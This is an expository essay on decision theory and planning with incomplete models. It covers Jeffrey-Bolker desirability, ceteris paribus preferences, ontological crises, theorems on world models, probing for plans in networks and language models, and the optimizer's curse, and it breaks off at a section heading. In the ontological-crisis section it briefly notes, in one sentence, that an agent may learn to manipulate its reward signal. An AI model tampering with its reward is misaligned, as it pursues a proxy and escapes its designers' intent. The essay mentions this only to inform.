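But the theory can favor an act that is evidence of a good outcome without being a cause of it. In an example that Broome takes from David Lewis, you and your twin each choose whether to act nice or nasty. You both get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you think so alike that your choices match with probability 0.9. Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. The theory therefore ranks acting nice higher, even though your choice has no influence on your twin's and you gain more by being nasty whatever your twin does.

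Broome answers by treating the theory as an account of value instead of a guide to action. On this view, learning that you were about to act nice would be good news, even if you ought to act nasty. Another option is to keep the propositions and change the rule for choosing, so that the agent compares what its acts would cause.

Some defenders of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory hold a view called subjective naturalism, which treats an agent as part of the world and asks how that world looks from the agent's own position. They require a theory of choice to have *richness*, which means covering every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself, and *austerity*, which means not making the agent evaluate anything it considers impossible. They argue that Savage's framework meets neither requirement. The agent has no probability for "I will take the lift", because acts are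 not among the states, and it has to rank acts it considers impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory meets both requirements, although at least one of its defenders thinks it also needs an account of how an agent comes to see itself as in control of something.

Richness is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it depends on what the agent can already consider. A robot that has never thought of crowds can satisfy it without any propositions about crowds. Austerity is risky because the agent can be wrong about what is possible. If the robot wrongly thinks it cannot spill coffee, its algebra leaves spills out, so it has no probabilities or desirabilities for a spill when one happens.

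### Demski's case against utilities over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski used the theory to criticise a view he called reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. If an agent cared about beauty, its utility function would have to detect beauty in a description of particles. Demski preferred to start from whatever the agent can think about, treating tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks.

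The essay also argues that requiring computability excludes some simple preferences. For example, an agent might get 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does.

1. Represent each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for a day when the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day.
2. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of any such string to within 1.
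3. Given a string of zeros only, the program must answer roughly −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first *n*.
4. Given *n* zeros followed by a 1, it reads the same *n* digits and gives the same answer. But the correct answer is 10.

Therefore, no such program can exist. The agent may still be able to calculate the desirability of the propositions it needs. Suppose it gives "I never press the button" a probability of ½, "I first press it on day 1" ¼, "I first press it on day 2" ⅛, and so on. After *n* days without a press, the probability that it ever presses the button is 1 ÷ (1 + 2<sup>*n*</sup>), which falls from ½ to ⅓, ⅕ and ⅑ over the first three days. The desirability of its position falls from 0 to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8. Pressing the button now has a desirability of 10, so the agent presses it at once. Demski acknowledged that an agent with a reason to wait might still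 put off pressing the button forever.

In comments on Demski's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy showed that propositions can be just as hard to evaluate. In her example, someone picks a computer program by tossing coins, and the agent presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. A program can calculate the probability that the agent presses the button by any given day, but the probability that it ever does is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Kosoy also doubted that such preferences were worth accommodating, because there may be no best policy for satisfying them. If every day of waiting brought a small bonus, waiting one more day would always be better, but waiting forever would be worst of all. Demski replied that the aim was to avoid ruling out preferences that people might really have.

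Other commenters objected to different steps of the argument. One proposed a model with just two states, "pressed" and "never pressed", which makes the utility trivial to calculate. Demski answered that the agent observes only whether it has pressed the button on a particular day, so its model must also represent days. John Wentworth rejected the assumption that an agent must be able to calculate its utility. A general can judge that a move makes victory more likely without working out the probability of victory. Alex Mennen thought that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory misdescribes how people deliberate, because they consider what might happen and how good each outcome would be. Demski replied that outcomes in Savage's sense include everything the agent cares about, which is far more than people imagine when they deliberate.

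Demski later conceded that the essay had shown only that one particular view has a plausibly more useful alternative. That seems right. A utility function over the coffee robot's sixteen model states is easy to compute, and together with probabilities it assigns a desirability to every proposition in the robot's vocabulary. The button argument is an objection to the claim that an agent needs a computable utility for every whole world before it can have coherent preferences, not to functions like this one.

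### Coffee rather than none, other things equal

People seldom state their preferences as numbers. They are more likely to tell a robot that they prefer coffee to no coffee, other things being equal. This ceteris paribus clause is comparative and applies to what someone wants rather than to what will happen.

The logician Georg Henrik von Wright formalized the idea in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), one of his principles is that a preference compares two propositions with everything it does not mention held fixed. To prefer *p* to *q* is to prefer "*p* and *r*" to "*q* and *r*", and "*p* and not *r*" to "*q* and not *r*", for every other proposition *r* under discussion.

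Without such a restriction, general preferences conflict. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, consider someone who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. If the first preference meant that every well-paid job was at least as good as every badly paid one, a well-paid job with long hours would be at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours. The second preference, read the same way, would imply the reverse, so the two jobs would have to be equally good, and the person could never add that they cared more about pay. Doyle and Wellman therefore compare only outcomes that are otherwise equivalent, and let the context determine what counts as equivalent.

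Suppose the robot's model of outcomes has a single variable, whether the person gets coffee. "Coffee rather than none" then tells it to make the delivery. Now add a variable for whether the office carpet stays clean, and suppose the robot's wheels are muddy:

| Option | Person gets coffee | Carpet stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | yes | no |
| Stay in the kitchen | no | yes |

The stated preference ranks coffee above no coffee when the carpet is in the same state in both cases. The robot's two options differ in both coffee and carpet, so the preference doesn't determine which one to choose. Adding "a clean carpet rather than a dirty one, other things equal" does not help, because someone could hold both preferences and choose either option. The person has to say how much coffee matters compared with the carpet.

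The gap grows quickly with the number of variables. Four yes/no variables give 16 outcomes and 120 pairs to compare. A preference about one variable directly ranks 8 of those pairs. If the person has an unconditional preference about each variable, the robot can rank only 65 pairs, even after drawing every conclusion that follows. With ten variables and ten such preferences, it can rank about 11% of the pairs.

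Sometimes preferences fail to rank outcomes even when nothing has to be traded off. Doyle and Wellman imagine that taller is better and thinner is better, but that people are short if and only if they are fat. If each preference compares only people who are alike in the other respect, neither ranks a tall, trim person above a short, fat one, because the two differ in both height and weight. Including an imaginary short, trim person makes the comparison possible, since the tall, trim person ranks above the imaginary one, who ranks above the short, fat one. A robot may likewise need to include outcomes it could never bring about in order to compare those it could.

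*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) represents such preferences as a network, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. For example, someone may prefer coffee to no coffee, a lid if there is coffee, and no lid if there isn't. These preferences rank all four outcomes, from best to worst: coffee with a lid, coffee without one, neither, and a lid alone.

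In a network without loops, a program can find the best outcome quickly by setting each variable to its preferred value in turn. Deciding whether one outcome is better than another can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Planners often have to compare outcomes this way because the best one may be unachievable.

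"Other things being equal" can also mean "other things being normal". *Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) distinguishes the two readings. Someone who prefers red wine to white does not want poisoned red wine instead of safe white. The preference does not apply to that choice, either because the wines also differ in whether they are poisoned (the equality reading) or because wine is not normally poisoned (the normality reading). The normality reading might help the robot with small differences, such as the battery power that every delivery uses. It would not help with muddy wheels unless the person considered a dirty carpet a normal part of getting coffee.

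### When the vocabulary itself changes

Adding the carpet left the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. An agent may also replace its vocabulary, and then the terms of its goal may no longer appear in its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment. In one example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how to evaluate a state.

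Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings or a reward signal avoids the problem, since the range of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc instead translates the goal into the new model. A map *φ* assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find *φ*, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's state changes and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

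De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its old model of the corridor has four positions, and its new model has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the same end in the old model, and the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third. It divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal was again to stand at the right-hand end. If the old positions had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

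De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also cannot add distinctions that were missing from the old goal. Suppose the robot values delivering coffee at 8 and then adds temperature to its model. If *φ* matches both "hot coffee delivered" and "lukewarm coffee delivered" with the old "coffee delivered", both are worth 8, so the robot has no reason to hurry. The Jeffrey–Bolker formula requires only that the probability-weighted average of the two values be 8. If three deliveries in four are hot, values of 10 for hot and 2 for lukewarm satisfy it, but so do 6 for hot and 14 for lukewarm, which would make the robot wait for the coffee to cool. A designer can add a general rule, such as preferring the simplest values that fit or those that change most smoothly between similar states, but such rules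 contain no information about whether people prefer hot coffee.

Kosoy proposed leaving the goal in its original, large-scale vocabulary. The agent would use finer models to predict what will happen to people or cups of coffee, without restating the goal in terms of particles. In reply, Demski doubted that human values stay within any fixed vocabulary. For example, someone may value beautiful things whether or not anyone sees them, and it is unclear what kinds of object that value applies to. Even the meaning of "coffee" can become unclear. If the kitchen starts to stock decaf and a drink made from roasted chicory, the robot can learn everything about their chemistry and still not know whether bringing either one counts as bringing coffee.

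## What trained agents and people represent when they plan

Engineers chose the coffee robot's four variables, so anyone can see what its plans leave open. A trained agent is harder to inspect because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in its network, and nobody decides what each one stands for. Some agents, called model-free, have no separate part that predicts the results of actions. Researchers have to infer what a trained agent represents from its choices or from the activity inside its network.

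### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning that someone could reconstruct such a model from the agent's choices. They assumed an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. They also assumed that the agent always sees the full current state and never chooses at random.

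A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then calling the lift, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance.

To see how choices reveal probabilities, suppose the lift comes after 90% of the robot's calls, and an observer who does not know this can set goals for the robot. The observer gives it two ways to succeed, and the robot commits to one with its first action. It succeeds if it beeps and then gets the lift at most *k* times in ten calls, or if it flashes its light and then gets the lift more than *k* times in ten calls.

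If *k* is 8, the chance of getting the lift more than eight times is 0.74, so a perfect agent flashes. If *k* is 9, flashing succeeds only if the lift comes all ten times, which has a probability of 0.35, so the agent beeps. Dividing the *k* at which it switches by the number of calls gives an estimate of 9/10. The switch means the true probability is between about 0.84 and 0.93, and a goal with more calls would narrow the range.

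An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. With a failure rate of one half, it could still flash when *k* is 9, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate *P̂* of a probability *P* nevertheless has a limit:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For the lift and goals of depth 101, which allow fifty calls, the error limit is about 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one with a failure rate of one half. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at the same depth is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible.

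The theorem depends on goals with several steps. An agent that only has to bring something about at the next step can choose perfectly without revealing any probabilities. Its choices would also be perfect in any environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With the depth setting at 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least trained agents to 0.032 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, the experimenters built all of these agents to learn an explicit model and plan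 with it, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model, but not that model-free agents have one.

The theorem covers model-free agents, but it concerns only the information in an agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history.

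### Agents that are good at only some things

Requiring a low failure rate on every goal is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only its current state and goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices can be used to estimate the transition's probability accurately, even if it makes mistakes elsewhere.

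In one demonstration, an agent learned a model of a 625-cell maze from limited experience. Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. So an agent can plan well with a model that is accurate in some places and badly wrong in others. A practical drawback of the test is that its user must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it.

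*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random or cannot see the whole state. For a randomising agent, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a fair coin whenever it had to choose between beeping and flashing, and its choices would reveal nothing.

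The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it chooses the way to succeed that is more likely to work. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden states. The hidden states therefore appear in the recovered model because whoever set the goals defined them in terms of those states.

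### What "the world" means in these proofs

The "world model" in these theorems is a table of transition probabilities over a list of states that the theorist fixes beforehand. With 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries. Even a table that is complete for those states and actions does not describe a possible world, partly because it does not settle what happens. If the lift comes with a probability of 0.9 each time someone calls it, ten calls can turn out in 1,024 ways, and the table allows all of them.

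The table also cannot include anything missing from the list of states, such as the temperature of the coffee, which none of the coffee robot's sixteen states records. The assumption of fixed probabilities could fail too. If the lift comes less often during conferences and no state records whether there is a conference, the probability of its coming is not fixed, and the theorem does not apply. The theorems therefore set a minimum for what a capable agent must represent about a given list of states, but they allow its plans to leave every other question open.

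*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. This makes incompleteness part of the definition.

### Models limited to what the agent does

How large a model has to be also depends on which actions it covers. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An *environment model* predicts observations for any sequence of actions. An *agent model* predicts the agent's actions for any sequence of observations. A *joint model* predicts only the actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together.

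In their example, the environment is like a hidden switch that is either up or down. One action, "reset", puts the switch in a random position, and the other, "hold", leaves it where it is. After each action, an unreliable sensor reports the position. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. After a reset and one report of "up", the probability that the switch is up is 0.8. If the agent holds and the sensor reports "up" again, the probability rises to 0.94, and after another hold and a third "up" report it is 0.98. Every further "up" report gives a new probability and so a new prediction about the next report. An environment model that covers arbitrarily long runs of "hold" therefore needs infinitely many states.

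If the switch is connected to a simple controller that never holds more than twice before it resets, long runs of "hold" no longer occur, and a joint model needs only five states. An environment model restricted to actions the controller might take needs six. Five are for ordinary predictions, and the sixth covers every question about an action the controller would not take at that point. The environment is simple throughout, with two hidden positions and a short rule that generates all the probabilities, but the models differ in how many situations they must tell apart.

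Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's own behaviour need not represent how the environment would respond to other behaviour. This matters because a planner has to consider options it will reject. With the restricted model, the controller could perfectly predict its usual routine but not what ten holds in a row would reveal. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem cannot rely on a model of one routine, because their goals vary too much. Baltieri and colleagues' results concern ideal models, so they don't show which kind of model a given trained network has learned.

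### Predicting only what matters for a choice

A model can also leave out differences between outcomes that have no effect on the choice. Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise in 2020 with the concept of *value equivalence*. Let *v*(*s*′) be the value of being in state *s*′. To evaluate action *a* in state *s*, a planner can add the immediate reward to the average value of the next state:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *v*(*s*′),

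where the sum covers all possible next states and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of ways of acting and a given set of value functions, if this calculation always gives the same results in both.

Suppose riding the lift leaves the coffee hot with probability 0.7 and cold with probability 0.3. If hot coffee is worth 10, lukewarm coffee 7 and cold coffee nothing, the average value is 7. A model that always predicts lukewarm coffee also gives 7, although the coffee is never lukewarm. Now suppose someone else values cold coffee at 10, lukewarm at 2 and hot at nothing. The true average for this person is 3, but the lukewarm model gives 2, so it is no longer equivalent to the true model once the set includes both people's values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fewer models remain equivalent as the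 sets grow, until only the one with the true probabilities is left.

This resembles the condition for a safe decision in a small world, that the value of a coarse state must equal the average value of the finer states it covers. Here, training aims to meet that condition. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero takes a compact internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. From each internal state, it also predicts how well the game will go and which moves look promising. Training corrects the predicted rewards, values and moves, but does not require the internal states to match future boards or images.

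*VPFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to robots and other agents that have to reach a goal. A predicted state only has to have the same value for reaching the goal as the actual future state, and the two can differ in other ways.

MuZero's success shows that an agent can plan with a model that was never trained to describe even the visible scene. The model's internal states may still contain information about the scene, because a network can keep details that its training does not require. If the goal changes from hot coffee to iced, a robot that relies on value equivalence may need distinctions that its model was not trained to make.

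### Looking facts up during planning

Agents built on language models often work in environments too large to fit in a prompt, such as a company's digital workspace, which may contain millions of files and records. An agent comparing several courses of action cannot try them all, because deleting a record in one trial would affect the others. It needs a simulator that predicts what each action would return.

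In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let a simulator make up to six queries for each predicted step, which read the real environment without changing it. The simulator can also run a short program to construct the predicted result. Earlier simulators of this kind used a fixed summary of the environment in a single prompt.

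The advantage is greatest when each fact shows where to find the next one. A customer's record may identify an account, the account may identify a policy, and the policy may point to an exception that decides whether a refund will go through. Suppose each of three such lookups reveals which of ten items to read next. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most four reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance faces 1,000 possible chains and may have to read hundreds of items to be reliable.

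Li and colleagues measured how often the course of action that an agent chose by simulation succeeded in the real environment. With the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and sixteen candidates per task, the success rates included these:

| Tasks | Summary in one prompt | Specially trained simulator | Simulator with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 14.0% | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Everyday apps, level 3 | 6.2% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
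| Office work across three applications | 7.1% | 33.0% | 42.0% |

Part of the improvement must come from facts that the other simulators did not have, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving things out. Still, this is a clear case of successful planning with partial representations. The simulator never has a description of the whole workspace, and it predicts a single response, such as a confirmation or an error message.

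Lookups have a limit specific to planning, because they show only the current workspace. To predict the second step of a plan, the simulator must predict, without a lookup, what the first step would have changed.

### Plans inside a game-playing network

Researchers can also look for plans in a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player on an 8-by-8 grid pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

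The experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Both did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network extra time to compute.

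A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activity. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally chose the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" at squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. They tested 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The table shows how often the network switched to the long route:

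| Layer of the network | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on those representations. It is weaker evidence about how much the plan leaves open. The decoded plan specifies where each box will go but not always which box will move first, and the network may represent the order in a form the probes were not designed to detect. Sokoban is also so small that a network could represent every detail of a future board, which it could not do for a future office.

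### Rhymes that language models choose in advance

A poet can choose the last word of a line before the words that lead up to it. Several groups have tested whether language models do the same. In one prompt, the first line of a couplet is about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied a variant of this prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model represented two possible rhymes in advance, "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line.

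*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes two stages of this kind of planning. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the upcoming rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation influences the words that lead up to the rhyme. The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested backward planning by altering a model's representation of the rhyme and checking whether the earlier words changed. They changed more than they do from random sampling alone in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

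*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can find a future rhyme in a model's activity even when that activity has little effect on the rhyme the model writes. Ma and Rui trained probes on about a thousand couplets for each model. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the probes could often predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect.

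Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models. They may therefore just use the activity at that word when they produce the rhyme, without having planned one at the line break.

Gemma-3-27B's plan seems partial, since it fixes a rhyme and leaves the rest of the line open. However, the experiment tested only for rhymes, so it could not have found a plan for the whole line. Ma and Rui ran a more informative control test, in which they trained probes to predict the word or word fragment eight places ahead in ordinary text. The probes did no better than guesses based on how common each word or fragment is. This suggests that the models do not normally hold a complete continuation in advance, at least not in a form that simple probes can detect. All these models are much weaker than the best ones now available, which may plan further ahead.

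### How people simplify a problem before planning

People also seem to choose which parts of a problem to represent. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) asked participants to move a dot around obstacles in on-screen mazes. They proposed that people first choose a *construal*, a simplified version of the maze that includes only some of the obstacles, and then plan within it. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible construals.

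In this theory, the value of a construal is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, minus a penalty for each obstacle included. Suppose each step and each included obstacle adds a one-point penalty. Someone who considers all seven obstacles finds a ten-step route, for a total penalty of 17. Someone who ignores every obstacle keeps running into them and needs 15 steps, for a total of 15. The best of the three construals includes only the two obstacles near the route, which gives the same ten steps as considering all seven, for a total of 12.

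After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Other experiments tested their memory of the obstacles, or hid each obstacle until the participant moved the cursor over it. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would represent when planning, and remembered them better.

These results support partial representation more directly than the experiments on networks do, because the participants could see every obstacle and still gave some of them little attention. But low awareness of an obstacle does not show that they left it out altogether. The theory also does not explain how people find a good construal with little effort. Comparing all 128 would take more work than planning with the full maze, so people must have some shortcut.

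Later studies suggest what the shortcuts might be. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, found that people avoid switching between simplifications as well as using complicated ones. They may therefore keep a simplification that suited earlier problems when a different one would now work better. In *How Attention Simplifies Mental Representations for Planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) found that people who attend to one part of a maze tend to take in whatever is nearby too. People built useful simplifications more easily when the relevant obstacles were on the same side. So what a person's plan leaves out depends partly on habit and the layout of the scene, as well as on what the task requires.

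## Acting on a plan whose model leaves things out

Agents plan with simplified models but act in a world that includes everything those models omit, so they can walk into an obstacle that their plan left out. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that for this reason even a program proved correct may not do what people want. The paper, written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, begins by describing a false alarm.

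### What a proof about a plan proves

On 5 October 1960, the rising moon reflected radar signals from the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, and the station reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York.

A proof of correctness would probably not have prevented this. Such a proof shows that any system that follows the program, which gives the steps, satisfies the specification, which states what the system should achieve. Smith preferred the name "relative consistency" because the program and the specification both describe the world in terms of the same model, and the proof never compares that model with the world. If nobody has thought of the moon, it is missing from both, and the proof still succeeds.

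A specification can also fail to express what its writers want. In Smith's example, a program must find numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given C = 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, although the writers wanted 2 and 7. In a blog post, egdaylight quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

The coffee robot can likewise prove from its axioms that taking the lift will succeed. During a power cut, the proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false.

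Smith largely accepted that engineers can test a model and put a limit on its errors. People usually trust a program because it has worked for a long time in its intended setting, and a proof is at best extra insurance. But nobody can test a missile defence system in a real nuclear war, and simulated wars are no substitute, because a simulation is also built from a model.

Where testing is possible, it can guarantee a plan's minimum chance of success even if the model is incomplete. Suppose tests establish that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within 0.01 of the true one. Over five steps these errors add up to at most 0.05, so a five-step plan that succeeds with probability 0.95 in the model succeeds with probability at least 0.90 in reality. The guarantee weakens with each additional step, and it no longer holds if conditions change after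 the tests.

A small error in a model can still put plans in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers an agent that may choose any policy, including policies that change over time. If the model's ranking of these policies differs at all from the true ranking, the model either ranks them all equal or reverses at least one pair. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon, but for a weaker standard that tolerates some error. A reversed pair does harm only if the agent chooses the worse policy, and searching for the best plan makes that more likely.

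### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans whose true values are all 0, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which averages about 2.5, so it expects about 2.5 on average and gets 0. With three plans the highest estimate averages 0.85, and with 10,000 it averages about 3.9.

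*The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The effect can occur even when some plans are better than others. If every estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is on average at least the value of the best plan, and the chosen plan cannot be worth more than that. In a note correcting some of their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen plan falls short of its estimate, shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

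Their remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of plans like these have mean *m* and variance *τ*², the errors have variance *σ*², and both follow normal distributions. The best guess about a plan with estimate *v* is then

*m* + [*τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*v* − *m*).

If *m* is 0 and both variances are 1, the agent should halve every estimate. The best-looking of 100 plans has an average estimate of 3.5, which the agent corrects to 1.8, the average true value of such plans. The correction does not change the order of the estimates when they are all equally reliable, but it can change which plan the agent chooses when some are less reliable than others. For example, an estimate of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.

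All this depends on knowing how large the errors are. If their standard deviation is really 2 but the agent believes it is 1, the winning plan's estimate averages 5.6, the agent corrects it to 2.8, and the plan is actually worth 1.1 on average. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger mismatch in a published model of a four-legged robot. The model's uncertainty estimates ranked its predictions well by reliability, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for accurate estimates. An agent using these estimates could tell which predictions were less reliable, but would correct for their errors far too little.

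Omissions also break the assumption that a model's errors about different plans are independent. If a model leaves out crowds, it may overrate every plan that uses the lift by a similar amount. Comparing those plans with one another will not reveal the error, but a record of past plans that turned out worse than predicted might.

Researchers make the same mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making in *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of a chosen policy with a model-based method known to exaggerate it for this reason.

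### Exploiting a learned model

An agent that searches step by step can do worse than one that chooses from a fixed list, because each step can move it towards plans that the model overrates by more. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how, in 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which was possible in the model but not in the game.

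Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in several published world models. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms and reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions in the model, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates 300 more like them, and repeats. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round, on 148 problems:

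| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted distance from the goal kept falling, but after 30 rounds the planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted distance was almost useless for telling failing plans from successful ones. The errors the planner exploited came from position labels in the training data that did not match the images.

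Such failures are common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual results stayed close on one simulated task, probably because the agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

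Tian and colleagues also found a fix. They trained a small network to infer the total movement between each pair of successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match it. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. The penalty catches predictions that are inconsistent with the agent's own actions. It would not detect that the model omits a locked glass door, because a predicted walk through the doorway would match the planned steps.

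### When the goal leaves something out

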